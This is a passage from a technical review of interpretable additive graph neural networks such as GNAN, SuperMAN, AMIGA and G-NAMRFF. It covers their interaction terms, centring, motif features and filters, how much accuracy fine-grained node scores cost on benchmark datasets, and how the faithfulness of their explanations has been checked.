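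On ten tabular datasets, the pair terms reduced the average error of the plain additive model by 16% for numerical predictions and 19% for classification. Random forests, which allow interactions of any order, reduced it by 17% and 21%. One dataset had 5,000 features and thus about 12.5 million pairs, but adding only 1,000 of them lowered the error rate from 3.95% to 2.91%, below the random forest's 3.25%. A model may therefore need only a tiny share of the possible pairs. Few people would read 1,000 heatmaps, though. Lou and colleagues suggest ranking the terms by how much they vary and looking at the largest.

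Selecting the right pairs takes a lot of data. In artificial tests with 100 features, the ranking needed about a million examples to place most of the true pairs near the top. Correlated features also produce false pairs. If x3 closely follows x2, an interaction between x1 and x2 looks like one between x1 and x3.

### Why pair terms need centring

Effects can move between a pair term and the one-feature curves without changing any prediction. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that this can make identical models look contradictory. For example, these three sets of terms all compute "both features are 1":

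| x1, x2 | Output | Pair term alone | Terms for x1, x2 and the pair | Centred: constant, x1, x2 and the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | ¼, −¼, −¼, +¼ |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, −1 | ¼, +¼, −¼, −¼ |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1, −1 | ¼, −¼, +¼, −¼ |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, −1 | ¼, +¼, +¼, +¼ |

With the pair term alone, neither feature seems to matter by itself. In the next column, each feature has a large positive effect and their interaction is negative.

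Lengerich and colleagues resolve this by counting as interaction only what no smaller set of features can explain. Every row and column of a pair's table must average zero, weighted by how common each case is. Their algorithm subtracts each row's mean from that row and adds it to the row feature's curve, does the same for the columns, and repeats until all the means are zero. It then moves the curves' means into the constant. Starting from the pair term alone, the row means are 0 and ½. After those are subtracted, the column means are −¼ and ¼, and subtracting these gives the centred version in the table.

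The same procedure would work for a group of two features in SuperMAN's encoder. Any function of two features splits into a curve for each feature and a centred pair term, so a reader could recover a score for each feature and one for their interaction, although Bechler-Speicher and colleagues describe such groups as gaining accuracy but losing feature-level interpretability. Recovering scores this way would be impractical for the group of 768 features in the fake-news data.

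The result depends on the weights. If each feature is independently 1 in 90% of cases instead of 50%, the pair term at (1, 1) shrinks from 0.25 to 0.01. When Lengerich and colleagues trained models to imitate COMPAS, the choice of weights changed the size of some one-feature effects and occasionally their sign. Centring can also remove obvious errors. In a model of Californian house prices, the heatmap for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean until the researchers centred it.

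Whether two variables interact can depend on the scale of the output. They interact in the product x1·x2, but not in its logarithm, log x1 + log x2. A pair term in a model with a sigmoid therefore describes an interaction in log-odds, not in probabilities.

Centring doesn't help when features carry nearly the same information. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) trained neural additive models on artificial data in which three features directly determined the target. When they replaced one of the three with a feature it had been computed from, the typical error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539. The two models have curves for different features, but the small difference in error gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

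### Pair terms on graphs

A pair term for two features of the same node belongs to that node, so the node keeps its exact score. Such a term can represent exclusive-or between the two features, but not the rule that a two-atom molecule is harmful only if it contains one carbon and one nitrogen atom.

Adding a term for each bond that depends on the types of both atoms could handle these molecules. Centring would move any effect explained by one atom alone into that atom's score. If carbon and nitrogen are equally common, the atoms' scores are zero, and the bond adds ½ for a mixed pair and −½ for a matching pair, on top of a constant of ½. Mutagenicity has 14 atom types, so one 14-by-14 heatmap would show all the bond terms. GNAN, SuperMAN, AMIGA and G-NAMRFF don't include such terms. Reddy and colleagues consider pair terms for features but leave them to future work because they would add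 many parameters.

### How AMIGA uses motifs

AMIGA (Attribute-Motif Interaction Graph Additive model) describes a node's surroundings by counting motifs, which are small patterns of edges such as triangles. The candidates are the 29 connected patterns with three to five nodes. An occurrence must match the pattern exactly, so a triangle doesn't also count as a three-node path.

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues keep the patterns that are unusually common in the training graphs compared with 500 randomly rewired copies of the training set. Each rewiring step replaces two edges a–b and c–d with a–d and c–b, so every node keeps its number of edges. If 4 of the 500 copies contain a pattern at least as often as the real data, its p-value is 5/501, or about 0.01. They keep a pattern if its p-value is at most 0.05 after a correction for testing many patterns and it is more common in the real data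 than in the average copy. This leaves 21 motifs for PROTEINS, a set of protein graphs, and between four and seven for the other datasets.

This selection ignores the labels, so it may keep a common motif that doesn't help predict toxicity and miss a rare one that does. The five-node limit also excludes the six-atom carbon ring, a common part of the ring systems that chemists associate with mutations. AMIGA can only detect such a ring indirectly, through the smaller patterns in it.

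For each node v, the model counts the occurrences of each motif that contain v, takes the logarithm of one plus the count, and standardises the result. These numbers form the vector c_v. The output before σ is:

s(G) = β_0 + Σ_v [F(x_v) + S(c_v) + A(x_v)·B(c_v)]

F is a sum of curves for the node's features, and S is a sum of curves for its motif counts. A and B are a second pair of such sums, and their product is the interaction between features and motifs. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues call F, S and this product channels.

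AMIGA can distinguish K3,3 from the triangular prism. Each node of the prism is in one triangle and six three-node paths, whereas each node of K3,3 is in no triangles and nine such paths, so either motif is enough to separate the graphs.

In graph-level tasks, a node's source score in GNAN is also a feature term times a structural term, the node's reach. AMIGA uses motif counts instead of distances, and F and S also let features and structure act separately. Neither model can do everything the other can. If all nodes have the same features, AMIGA gives the same output for one ring of twelve nodes as for two separate rings of six, because every motif count is the same. GNAN can tell them apart by the distances between nodes.

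AMIGA's node scores never depend on another node's features. This avoids blurring but also prevents the model from solving the carbon–nitrogen example. Two-atom molecules contain no motifs, so the output is again a sum of one term per atom. The design would also be a poor fit for classifying a paper by the words in neighbouring papers, and Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues test it only on whole graphs.

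Because the interaction is a single product, a reader has 2(d + M) functions to inspect for d features and M motifs, instead of a separate one for each of the d·M combinations. But the product also gives every atom type the same pattern of interactions across all motifs, multiplied by a number for that type. For example, A·B can't exactly represent a case where carbon is harmful only in triangles, nitrogen only in squares and oxygen only in five-node rings, although separate functions for each combination could.

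### Fixing AMIGA's three channels

Moving constants between the channels could change the explanation without changing the prediction, so AMIGA centres every curve by subtracting its average. It takes this average over the nodes in each training graph and then over graphs, which gives small and large graphs equal weight. For example, if a curve is 1 at both nodes of one graph and 0 at all eight nodes of another, AMIGA subtracts 0.5, whereas the plain average over all ten nodes is 0.2.

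Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues prove that this fixes the three channels. Any function g of a node's features x and motif counts c has exactly one decomposition

g(x, c) = constant + p(x) + q(c) + r(x, c)

in which p and q average zero and r averages zero over x for every c, and over c for every x. This is the rule for pair terms again, with all the features as one variable and all the motif counts as the other. The proof constructs the parts from averages. For example, the constant is the overall average of g, and p(x) is the average of g over all c, minus that constant. These parts are uncorrelated under the reference distribution. If there were two such decompositions, the mean squares of the differences between their parts would add up to zero, so every difference would be zero.

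The theorem fixes each channel as a whole but not the curves within it. A node in many four-node paths is usually in many three-node paths too, so part of S could often be moved from one motif's curve to the other's with little effect on predictions. A single motif's score is exact for the trained model, but another model with nearly the same predictions could give that motif a different score.

The reference distribution also combines features and motif counts as if they were independent. A hydrogen atom with one bond can't be part of a ring, but the average includes hydrogen atoms in rings. No training molecule contains such an atom, so the data don't determine what the output for it should be. Two models could therefore make the same prediction for every real molecule but divide it differently between the channels.

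By the published formulas, centring also limits what AMIGA can predict. The constant β_0 is added once per graph, and every curve averages zero over the training data, so no term adds a fixed amount for every atom. The average contribution per atom can still differ from zero if features and motif counts are correlated, because the product A·B then need not average zero. But if the training set consisted only of carbon rings with six or more atoms, every centred curve would be zero at every node, and the model would output β_0 whatever the ring's size. This may be one reason why AMIGA predicted polarisability less accurately than GNAN, since polarisability tends to grow with a molecule's size. A term proportional to the number of nodes would remove the restriction.

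### Reading one molecule

For one molecule from Mutagenicity, Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues report these totals:

| Part of the score | Total over all atoms |
|---|---|
| Features | −0.70 |
| Structure | +0.12 |
| Interaction | −2.25 |
| Constant β_0 | +0.67 |
| Output before the sigmoid | −2.16 |

The sigmoid turns −2.16 into a probability of about 10% for label 1. Since label 1 means non-mutagenic in this version of the data, the model assigns a probability of about 90% to the molecule being mutagenic. Without the interaction channel, the output before the sigmoid would be +0.09, which corresponds to a nearly even chance.

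The same prediction can be divided by atom. Three bromine atoms contribute −0.87 each, or −2.61 of the atoms' total of −2.83. Most of each bromine atom's contribution, −0.64, comes from the interaction between bromine and a motif labelled m_3. The theorem determines the −2.25 for the whole interaction channel, but not how it is split between m_3 and the other three motifs.

A reader can also sum over atoms to get one structural score per motif and one interaction score per combination of feature and motif. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues also score individual occurrences of a motif. Suppose a node is in three triangles, and its curve for triangles is 0.5 at a count of three and −0.1 at zero. Each triangle gets a third of the 0.6 difference, or 0.2, and the −0.1 stays in a separate baseline. This equal split is the Shapley value for that node's occurrences, because the curve depends only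 on their number. The curve can be nonlinear, so removing one triangle may change the output by more or less than 0.2.

### How G-NAMRFF filters features

G-NAMRFF works in the opposite order from GNAN. It first mixes each feature with its values at nearby nodes, then applies a curve to the result. The mixing is linear and uses the normalised Laplacian L, which subtracts a weighted sum of the neighbours' values from a node's own value:

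(Lx)_i = x_i − Σ_j x_j/√(d_i·d_j), summed over the neighbours j of i

Here d_i is the number of edges at node i. Applying L twice reaches nodes two edges away, and so on. The filtered feature is

x̃ = α_0·x + α_1·Lx + … + α_R·L^R x

with learned coefficients α_0 to α_R that all features share. Each filtered feature then has its own shape function, and the model adds up the results.

The shape functions come from Gaussian processes, a method that treats an unknown function as random. A kernel sets how closely related the function's values are at two inputs. Reddy and colleagues use

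K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2Θ²))

which is 1 for equal inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width Θ. The resulting functions are smooth.

They first consider a kernel that multiplies the squared difference by the weight of the edge between the two nodes, so that connected nodes with similar features would get similar outputs. But if unconnected nodes have an edge weight of 0, this kernel equals 1 for them however different their features are. The final model avoids this problem by putting the graph into the filter and then using the ordinary kernel.

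Computing with the kernel directly is slow for large datasets, so G-NAMRFF approximates it with random Fourier features, a fixed set of M random cosines:

f_k(x̃) = √(2/M) · Σ_m w_km · cos(a_m·x̃ + b_m)

The model draws each frequency a_m from a normal distribution and each shift b_m uniformly between 0 and 2π, and training changes only the weights w_km. Over random shifts, the average of 2·cos(ax + b)·cos(ax′ + b) is cos(a(x − x′)). Averaging this over normally distributed frequencies gives a bell curve in x − x′, which is the kernel being approximated.

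With d features, the model has only d·M + R + 1 learned parameters. In the earlier comparison with GNAN, this gives the 168-fold reduction that Reddy and colleagues advertise. The ratio would be about 44 if GNAN had 32 units per layer instead of 64. For Mutagenicity, where Reddy and colleagues use 200 cosines and a filter of order six, it is about 90 against 64-unit networks. Having fewer parameters reduces the computation needed for training, but the explanation is no shorter because there is still one curve per feature.

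### What mixing before scoring buys

The main objection to G-NAMRFF is that filtering mixes nodes before the model scores them. But this mixing also lets it solve the carbon–nitrogen example. Take a feature that is 1 for nitrogen and 0 for carbon, and a filter with α_0 = 1 and α_1 = −½. In a two-atom molecule, both atoms then get the average of their two values. Let the shape function be 0 at 0 and 1, and 1 at ½:

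| Molecule | Filtered value at each atom | Score of each atom | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon–carbon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carbon–nitrogen | ½ | 1 | 2 |
| Nitrogen–nitrogen | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The atoms' scores add up to the output, but they are receiving scores. Replacing a carbon with a nitrogen raises the output by 2 if the other atom is carbon and lowers it by 2 if the other atom is nitrogen, so no fixed score for nitrogen could describe both changes. In this example, the same step produces both the expressivity and the blurring.

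G-NAMRFF still adds up separate terms for different features, so it can't compute exclusive-or between two features of one isolated node. It also fails if carbon–nitrogen and oxygen–sulfur molecules are harmful but carbon–oxygen and nitrogen–sulfur ones aren't, because each atom type contributes the same amount in both kinds of molecule. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* mixes features more subtly, because its node-level version keeps one curve per feature but computes neighbours' weights from node representations.

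The blurring can also extend well beyond immediate neighbours. With the order-six filter for Mutagenicity, an atom's score can depend on atoms up to six bonds away, in molecules that average 30 atoms.

L^h includes the node itself and nodes at shorter distances as well as those h edges away, so the size of α_h doesn't generally show how important nodes h edges away are, although Reddy and colleagues suggest it does. In the two-atom molecule, applying L twice gives exactly twice the result of applying it once, so setting α_1 = −½ and α_2 = 0 gives the same filter as α_1 = 0 and α_2 = −¼. The second setting seems to give weight to atoms two bonds away, but the molecule has none. It would be safer to compute the complete filter and plot the weight one node has for another against the distance between them.

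### Choosing between the designs

Each design solves a different problem:

| | GNAN | GNAN with pair terms within nodes | AMIGA | G-NAMRFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or between two features of one node | No | Yes | No | No |
| Exclusive-or between two bonded atoms | No | No | No | Yes |
| K3,3 against the prism, all features equal | No | No | Yes, with a suitable motif | No |
| Exact score for what a node's own features add | Yes | Yes | Yes | Generally not |
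| Functions to inspect with 500 features | 501 | 125,251 with all pairs | 1,014 with seven motifs | 500, plus the filter |

For molecules, AMIGA is easy to read because it treats the atom type as a single variable. Its Mutagenicity model has two bar charts for the 14 atom types and eight curves for the four motifs. With hundreds of word features, every design in the table would produce too many plots. Pair terms would be practical only if a few pairs accounted for most of the interactions.

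## How much accuracy do fine-grained scores cost in tests?

The best way to measure how much accuracy is lost to fine-grained scores is to train the same model repeatedly on the same data, changing only which parts of the input have their own score. SuperMAN nearly allows this, because the designer can regroup the graphs and keep the rest of the method. Comparisons between additive models and black-box networks are more common but harder to interpret, because the models also differ in many other ways. Three papers have compared GNAN with black-box networks and reached different conclusions.

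### Regrouping the blood tests

*Interpretable Graph Learning Over Sets of Temporally-Sparse Data* (Zerio, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, 2025), which became the SuperMAN paper, compared the six groupings of Crohn's disease tests described earlier. The data come from Danish health registries and cover 8,567 people who later developed the disease and an equal number of controls of the same age. The final test used a held-out tenth of these people, about 1,700.

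The table shows the average AUPRC, multiplied by 100, and its standard deviation over three runs. Random guessing would give about 50. The third column shows how many of the 136 pairs of tests share a subset, which lets the model combine them non-linearly.

| Grouping | Subsets | Pairs that share a subset | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 17 | 0 | 79.66 ± 0.96 |
| Clustering of the tests' effects | 14 | 4 | 79.04 ± 7.8 |
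| Mostly pairs | 10 | 7 | 81.50 ± 1.3 |
| Biological function | 7 | 22 | 83.93 ± 0.27 |
| Standard diagnostic panels | 6 | 17 | 79.06 ± 3.4 |
| Broad categories | 6 | 21 | 75.21 ± 2.3 |

Giving each of the 17 tests its own score lowers accuracy by 4.3 points compared with the biological grouping, which gives only three tests their own score. But coarser groupings are not always more accurate. The broad categories allow almost as many interactions as the biological grouping, yet their accuracy is 8.7 points lower, and 4.5 points lower than with no grouping. Which tests are grouped together seems to matter more than the number of interactions.

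One possible reason is that the tests in a subset share an encoder. The broad categories put CRP with four measures of white blood cells, and iron with three vitamins, so the model has to use one set of curves for quite different tests in each of these subsets. Testing a version with one encoder per test inside each subset would show how much this sharing reduces accuracy.

Each grouping was also run only three times. The biological grouping's lead over no grouping is about seven times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The 1.8-point gain from pairs is only about twice its standard error and could easily be chance with so few runs. The clustered grouping varied so much between runs that we can't rank it against any of the others. If Zerio and colleagues picked the winner by its test results, its score is probably a little too high, as the best of several attempts usually is.

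Zerio and colleagues compare SuperMAN with eight black-box models on this task. It beats all eight when it uses the biological grouping, but that version gives no individual score to 14 of the 17 tests. A clinic that wanted a score for every test would need the ungrouped version, which falls behind four of the black-box models.

In an earlier comparison, SuperMAN with the biological grouping reached an AUROC of 83.6, ahead of gradient boosting (81.7) and a random forest (80.8), two methods that combine many decision trees. However, Zerio and colleagues gave the tree methods each date in a patient's record as an independent example, with missing test results filled in, while SuperMAN received the patient's whole history. Its 1.9-point lead over gradient boosting may come from this extra information, so the comparison doesn't show that an additive structure doesn't reduce accuracy.

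### Calibration and noise

Zerio and colleagues also report the expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability of disease and the share of people who developed it. SuperMAN has the lowest value, 0.028, while six black-box models range from 0.035 to 3.32. As a fraction, this error can't exceed 1, so the table probably mixes fractions and percentages. An error of 0.028% is very unlikely, because with the usual ten bins, chance variation among 1,700 people would give even a perfectly calibrated model an error of around 2%. SuperMAN's error is therefore probably 2.8%, which is worse than the 2.16% and 2.40% of two of the black-box models.

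The tests with noisy data are more favourable to SuperMAN. When Zerio and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every test result, SuperMAN's AUROC fell by 0.5%, compared with 11% for mTAND and 36% for Raindrop, two black-box models for irregular time series. But the advantage over Raindrop depends on the kind of noise. When the noise was proportional to each result, the two models' AUROC fell by about the same amount at the highest noise level, 7.5% and 7.2%.

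Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 500 days to the time gaps lowered SuperMAN's AUROC by only 0.7%. This robustness is useful if the dates are unreliable, but it also suggests that the model makes little use of timing, even though preserving the gaps between tests was a main reason for representing the record as graphs.

### Intensive care and fake news

The versions of the work differ on what SuperMAN predicts for the 11,988 intensive-care patients in the PhysioNet 2012 data. In *Graph Mixing Additive Networks*, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues call the task in-hospital mortality, but the abstract of the later, published *SuperMAN* paper calls it length of stay. Length of stay is probably correct for both, because both versions use the same patients and about 93% of the cases in the SuperMAN task are positive, which is plausible for stays of more than 72 hours but not for deaths.

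SuperMAN's AUPRC on this task is 97.41, against 97.00 for a competing model. Guessing already gives about 93, so the difference is weak evidence. *Graph Mixing Additive Networks* reports more informative AUROC results, with 76.6 for the additive model and 72.5 for the best of nine black-box models. Only the breathing-related signals share a subset in that model, so most of the 36 signals keep their own score. However, the black-box figures seem to come from an earlier study, and their standard deviations are as large as 5.6 points. The result suggests that scoring most signals separately can work well on this task, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the model would lose if the breathing-related signals had separate scores too.

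On GossipCop, the model classified 97.3% of news stories correctly, compared with 96.8% for the best of four black-box graph networks. The test set contains about 546 stories, so the difference is roughly three stories. The result is compatible with either no loss of accuracy or a small one.

### Three verdicts on GNAN

In the original GNAN paper, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues conclude that the model is about as accurate as black-box networks. It came first or second among seven models on nine of 13 tasks, and was the most accurate on Tolokers, a network of crowdsourcing workers, and ogb-arxiv, a large citation network. Its biggest shortfall in accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, on NCI1, a set of molecules tested against cancer cells.

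Later papers report less favourable results for GNAN. The table compares it with the best black-box network in each paper, on the four datasets that all three papers use. PTC is a small set of molecules labelled by whether they cause cancer in rodents. All scores are out of 100.

| Dataset | Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, accuracy: GNAN / best black box | Reddy and colleagues, accuracy: GNAN / best black box | Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues, AUROC: GNAN / best black box |
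|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 72.2 / 73.1 | 66.6 / 75.7 | 75.1 / 86.8 |
| NCI1 | 76.9 / 80.5 | 50.9 / 68.2 | 65.1 / 86.8 |
| PROTEINS | 73.2 / 73.9 | 59.6 / 71.0 | 82.1 / 81.1 |
| PTC | 64.9 / 67.1 | 55.1 / 57.1 | 50.1 / 59.3 |

The original comparison probably understates the loss of accuracy because some of its black-box networks did poorly. On Mutagenicity, three of the six were only 64% to 67% accurate. Reddy and colleagues reached 67% on the same dataset with a neural additive model that doesn't use the bonds between atoms.

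The original results for QM9 raise a similar doubt. GNAN had the lowest error on all three chemical properties that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested. But for one of them, the energy of a molecule's highest occupied orbital, all seven models had errors between 1.40 and 1.46, and GNAN led by less than 1%. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues got an error of 0.42 electronvolts just by adding up scores for the atoms' own features. If the original errors are also in electronvolts, none of the seven models learned much, and their ranking means little.

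Reddy and colleagues probably didn't train GNAN well. Its 50.9% accuracy on NCI1 is about what guessing would give, since the two classes are about equal in size. On PROTEINS, it scores about 60%, the same as always choosing the larger class. On Cornell, a small network of web pages, all four of their black-box scores match those in the original GNAN paper, including the standard deviations, but GNAN's score drops from 85.7% to 71.8%. They presumably reused the published black-box scores and retrained only GNAN.

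Some of the other differences may arise because the two papers split the data differently. On PubMed, GNAN's accuracy falls from 86.9% in its own paper to 75.1% in the other, but the black-box networks also lose between 6 and 10 points.

The 2026 rerun by Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues is the fairest of the three comparisons because all models used the same data splits, and each got 30 random combinations of settings per dataset and five final runs. But it may understate GNAN's performance on NCI1. An accuracy of 76.9% on two equally common classes normally goes with an AUROC of at least 77, far above the 65.1 in the rerun. The rerun also searched only networks with two or three layers, while Reddy and colleagues list five for the original GNAN.

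There is no such contradiction for Mutagenicity, where GNAN's original accuracy of 72.2% is consistent with its AUROC of 75.1 in the rerun. The main change is in GIN, a standard message-passing network, which had an accuracy of 69.4% in the original paper but an AUROC of 86.8 in the rerun. I therefore put more weight on the 12-point gap between the two models in the rerun than on the original claim of parity.

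### G-NAMRFF and the price of blurring

G-NAMRFF performs worse than the best black-box network on all six of Reddy and colleagues' node-level datasets. The gap ranges from 1.4 points on Cora, a citation network, to 7.3 points on ogbn-products, a large network of products. G-NAMRFF does match or beat some of the weaker black-box networks, but the results don't support the paper's claim that it matches or exceeds black-box networks on all six datasets.

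On graph-level tasks, G-NAMRFF comes first on two of five datasets, PTC and MUTAG. It leads by almost 12 points on MUTAG, but that dataset has only 188 molecules. About two thirds of them belong to one class, so the black-box networks, which scored between 64% and 68%, had learned almost nothing. On the much larger Mutagenicity dataset, G-NAMRFF is 4 points behind the best black-box network.

A more useful comparison is between two versions of G-NAMRFF itself. One mixes each feature only with its values at direct neighbours, and the other also mixes in values from further away, which makes the node scores harder to assign to individual nodes:

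| Dataset | Direct neighbours only | Wider mixing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 69.0 | 71.7 | 2.7 |
| Cora | 75.3 | 79.8 | 4.5 |
| PTC | 55.7 | 61.9 | 6.3 |
| Cornell | 64.1 | 73.5 | 9.4 |
| ogbn-products | 55.7 | 72.1 | 16.4 |

The gains show that information from distant nodes is valuable, but a model can use that information and still keep exact source scores, as GNAN does. Even in the tests by Reddy and colleagues, which probably understate GNAN's accuracy, it was within 2 points of the wider version of G-NAMRFF on Cora and Cornell. GNAN ran out of memory on ogbn-products, so the obstacle there was computation.

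### Results with AMIGA

The rerun by Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues covers ten datasets. These are the results for the eight with real molecules or proteins. The first four rows show AUROC, where higher is better, and the last four show mean absolute error, where lower is better:

| Dataset | Training graphs | GNAN | G-NAMRFF | AMIGA | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTC | 240 | 0.501 | 0.555 | 0.574 | 0.593 |
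| PROTEINS | 779 | 0.821 | 0.786 | 0.733 | 0.811 |
| NCI1 | 2,877 | 0.651 | 0.734 | 0.768 | 0.868 |
| Mutagenicity | 3,035 | 0.751 | 0.698 | 0.828 | 0.868 |
| Crippen | 788 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| QM9, dipole moment | 91,581 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| QM9, polarisability | 91,581 | 2.66 | 3.46 | 3.35 | 0.44 |
| QM9, orbital energy | 91,581 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

AMIGA closes about two thirds of the accuracy gap between GNAN and the best black-box network on Mutagenicity, and about half of it on NCI1. Since AMIGA also has an exact score for every node, that part of the gap came from GNAN describing a graph only by the distances between its nodes, rather than from scoring each node.

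Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues also trained AMIGA without some of its channels. On Mutagenicity, the feature channel alone gives an AUROC of 0.755, slightly more than GNAN's 0.751. So GNAN's distance function seems to have added nothing to a plain sum of atom scores on this dataset. Adding either the structural or the interaction channel raises AMIGA's AUROC to about 0.80, and adding both raises it to 0.828.

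The opposite happens on PROTEINS, where GNAN scores 0.821, the highest of all six models, while the full AMIGA reaches 0.733 and the feature channel alone only 0.649. AMIGA also does worse than GNAN on polarisability, perhaps because its centring limits how its output can depend on a molecule's size. If size also helps to distinguish the two classes of protein, the same limit would explain both results. The PROTEINS test sets have only 167 graphs, though, so GNAN's 0.01 lead over GIN could be chance.

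### What makes the cost small or large

A model can give fine-grained scores without losing accuracy if its terms match the true rule. The rerun includes two artificial datasets from earlier work, BA-Reg 1 and BA-Reg 2. Their random graphs contain "houses", groups of five nodes that form a square with a triangular roof. In BA-Reg 1, the target is the sum of the node features inside the houses. AMIGA's error was 4.2, compared with 108.4 for GIN and 372.1 for GNAN. Without the interaction channel, AMIGA's error was 462.4, because the model then couldn't make a feature count only inside a house. In BA-Reg 2, the target is the number of houses, and the structural channel alone reduced the error from 5.15 to 0.01.

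These tasks suit AMIGA unusually well because its motifs can have up to five nodes and a house has exactly five. The results show that a model can give exact node scores and still be very accurate, but they don't show how often real data will have such a convenient structure.

On Crippen, a small mismatch between model and target can greatly increase a model's error. The target is an estimate of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, calculated by adding up one contribution per atom, so the correct answer is a sum of node scores. But an atom's contribution depends on the atoms bonded to it, and neither GNAN nor AMIGA can let one atom's type change another atom's term. AMIGA's error is about two and a half times GIN's, and GNAN's is almost five times GIN's. A model with terms for bonded pairs of atoms might be much more accurate while keeping its output easy to split into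 separate contributions.

The amount and quality of the data matter too, because a model that can represent more functions doesn't necessarily predict better when it learns from limited examples. On NCI1, AMIGA had an AUROC of 0.782 without its structural channel and 0.768 with it. The full model could have matched the higher score by setting that channel to zero, but training didn't find that solution. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so the channel may have done no harm, but it brought no measurable benefit.

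On PTC, which has only 240 training molecules, all six models scored between 0.50 and 0.59. Black-box networks can represent interactions that additive models can't, but they had too few examples to learn them reliably, so using an additive model reduced accuracy little. QM9 has 91,581 training molecules, and its simulated labels contain no measurement noise. There, the best additive model's error was 1.6 times GIN's for the dipole moment, twice GIN's for the orbital energy and six times GIN's for polarisability.

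## How have the scores been checked?

A model can predict well while its explanations point to the wrong parts of the input. Researchers have checked the scores of additive graph networks by adding them up, comparing them with known rules, retraining or perturbing the model, and asking whether the results fit expert knowledge. Adding up the scores is conclusive but tests little. The other checks could reveal more, but some are nearly impossible to fail.

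### Adding up the scores

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues argue that AMIGA's scores are faithful because they add up exactly to the output, and Bechler-Speicher and colleagues argue the same for SuperMAN. Adding up to the output is a weak requirement on its own, though, because a method that gave the whole output to one arbitrary node and zero to the rest would also meet it.

The scores are informative because they have a second property, which is that a part's score doesn't depend on the content of other parts. In AMIGA, a node's score changes only if its own features or motif counts change. In GNAN, a source score changes only if the node's own features or the shape of the graph changes. Receiving scores lack this property, since a node's receiving score can change when only its neighbours' features change.

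Neither property shows whether the scores are true of real molecules. If we trained AMIGA on molecules with shuffled labels, its predictions would be worthless, but its scores would still add up exactly to them.

### Explanations that only carry a code

Networks without the second property can give misleading explanations. In many self-explaining graph networks, an extractor selects a small subgraph and a classifier predicts the label from it, so the subgraph serves as the explanation. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) proved in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* that several of these networks can make perfect predictions while their explanations are unrelated to the task.

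In one example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one isolated green node and one isolated violet node. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red ones. The extractor can compare the two counts, then select the violet node for a positive graph and the green node for a negative one. The classifier only has to learn which colour goes with which label. Every prediction is correct, but every explanation shows a node that is present in all the graphs, regardless of label. Training can even reward this solution, because several of these networks are penalised for large explanations and one node is the smallest explanation possible.

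Azzolin and colleagues first trained three kinds of network to produce meaningless explanations they had chosen. The networks' explanations closely matched the chosen ones in 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset, and accuracy never fell by more than about 2 percentage points. Similar explanations also appeared in ordinary training. One network classified 87% of handwritten digits correctly while highlighting background pixels.

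They then checked the tests themselves by running them on the deliberately bad explanations. The table shows the percentage of these explanations that each test rejected, as a range over the three kinds of network. MUTAG contains molecules, and SST2P contains sentences represented as graphs.

| Test | Red and blue nodes | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the explanation: does the prediction change? | 15–27 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
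| Remove everything else: does the prediction stay the same? | 12–32 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| EST | 48–49 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

EST, their own test, keeps the explanation and removes parts of the rest of the graph in many different ways. It rejects the explanation if any of these removals changes the prediction. This is stricter, but it can reject a good explanation if a partial graph is so unusual that the network behaves erratically. It also accepts explanations that include too much. One network returned entire sentences as explanations, and EST rejected none of them.

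*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, by Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), had already shown that an explanation can do well on one faithfulness metric and badly on another. A good result on one metric is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

AMIGA can't use the green node as a code. The node has the same features and no motifs in every graph, so its score is always the same. For GNAN, the answer depends on which score we read. Suppose that the red and blue nodes are all connected to each other, directly or indirectly, and that ρ is 1 for unconnected nodes and 0 otherwise. Blue nodes have feature terms adding up to 1, red nodes −1, and the other two 0. With three blue nodes and two red ones, GNAN produces these scores:

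| Node | Source score | Receiving score |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three blue nodes | +1/3 | 0 |
| Each of the two red nodes | −1/3 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 1/6 |
| Violet | 0 | 1/6 |
| Total | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The output is positive exactly when there are more blue nodes than red ones, so this model is always right. Its receiving scores still add up exactly, but they give all the credit to the green and violet nodes, as in the failure that Azzolin and colleagues describe. The source scores give the correct explanation.

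Training is unlikely to produce such an extreme ρ, because nothing in GNAN rewards small explanations. But the example shows that an additive structure alone doesn't rule out this failure. The green node's source score can also include effects of the graph's shape. If its feature terms were not zero, its score would grow with the number of red and blue nodes.

### Recovering known effects

To find out whether a model has learned the right rule, we need data where we know the rule. This is rare outside artificial data, as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues therefore generated 2,000 random graphs with 12 nodes each. Every node v has two random features, x_v1 and x_v2, and belongs to p_v three-node paths and t_v triangles. The target for each graph is

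Σ_v [3·sin(x_v1) + 3·(1 − e^(−p_v/5)) + 3·tanh(x_v2)·(1 − e^(−t_v/2))] + noise

The first term is a pure feature effect, the second is a pure structural effect, and the third is an interaction. AMIGA received only the total for each graph and had to infer how much each node and each kind of effect contributed.

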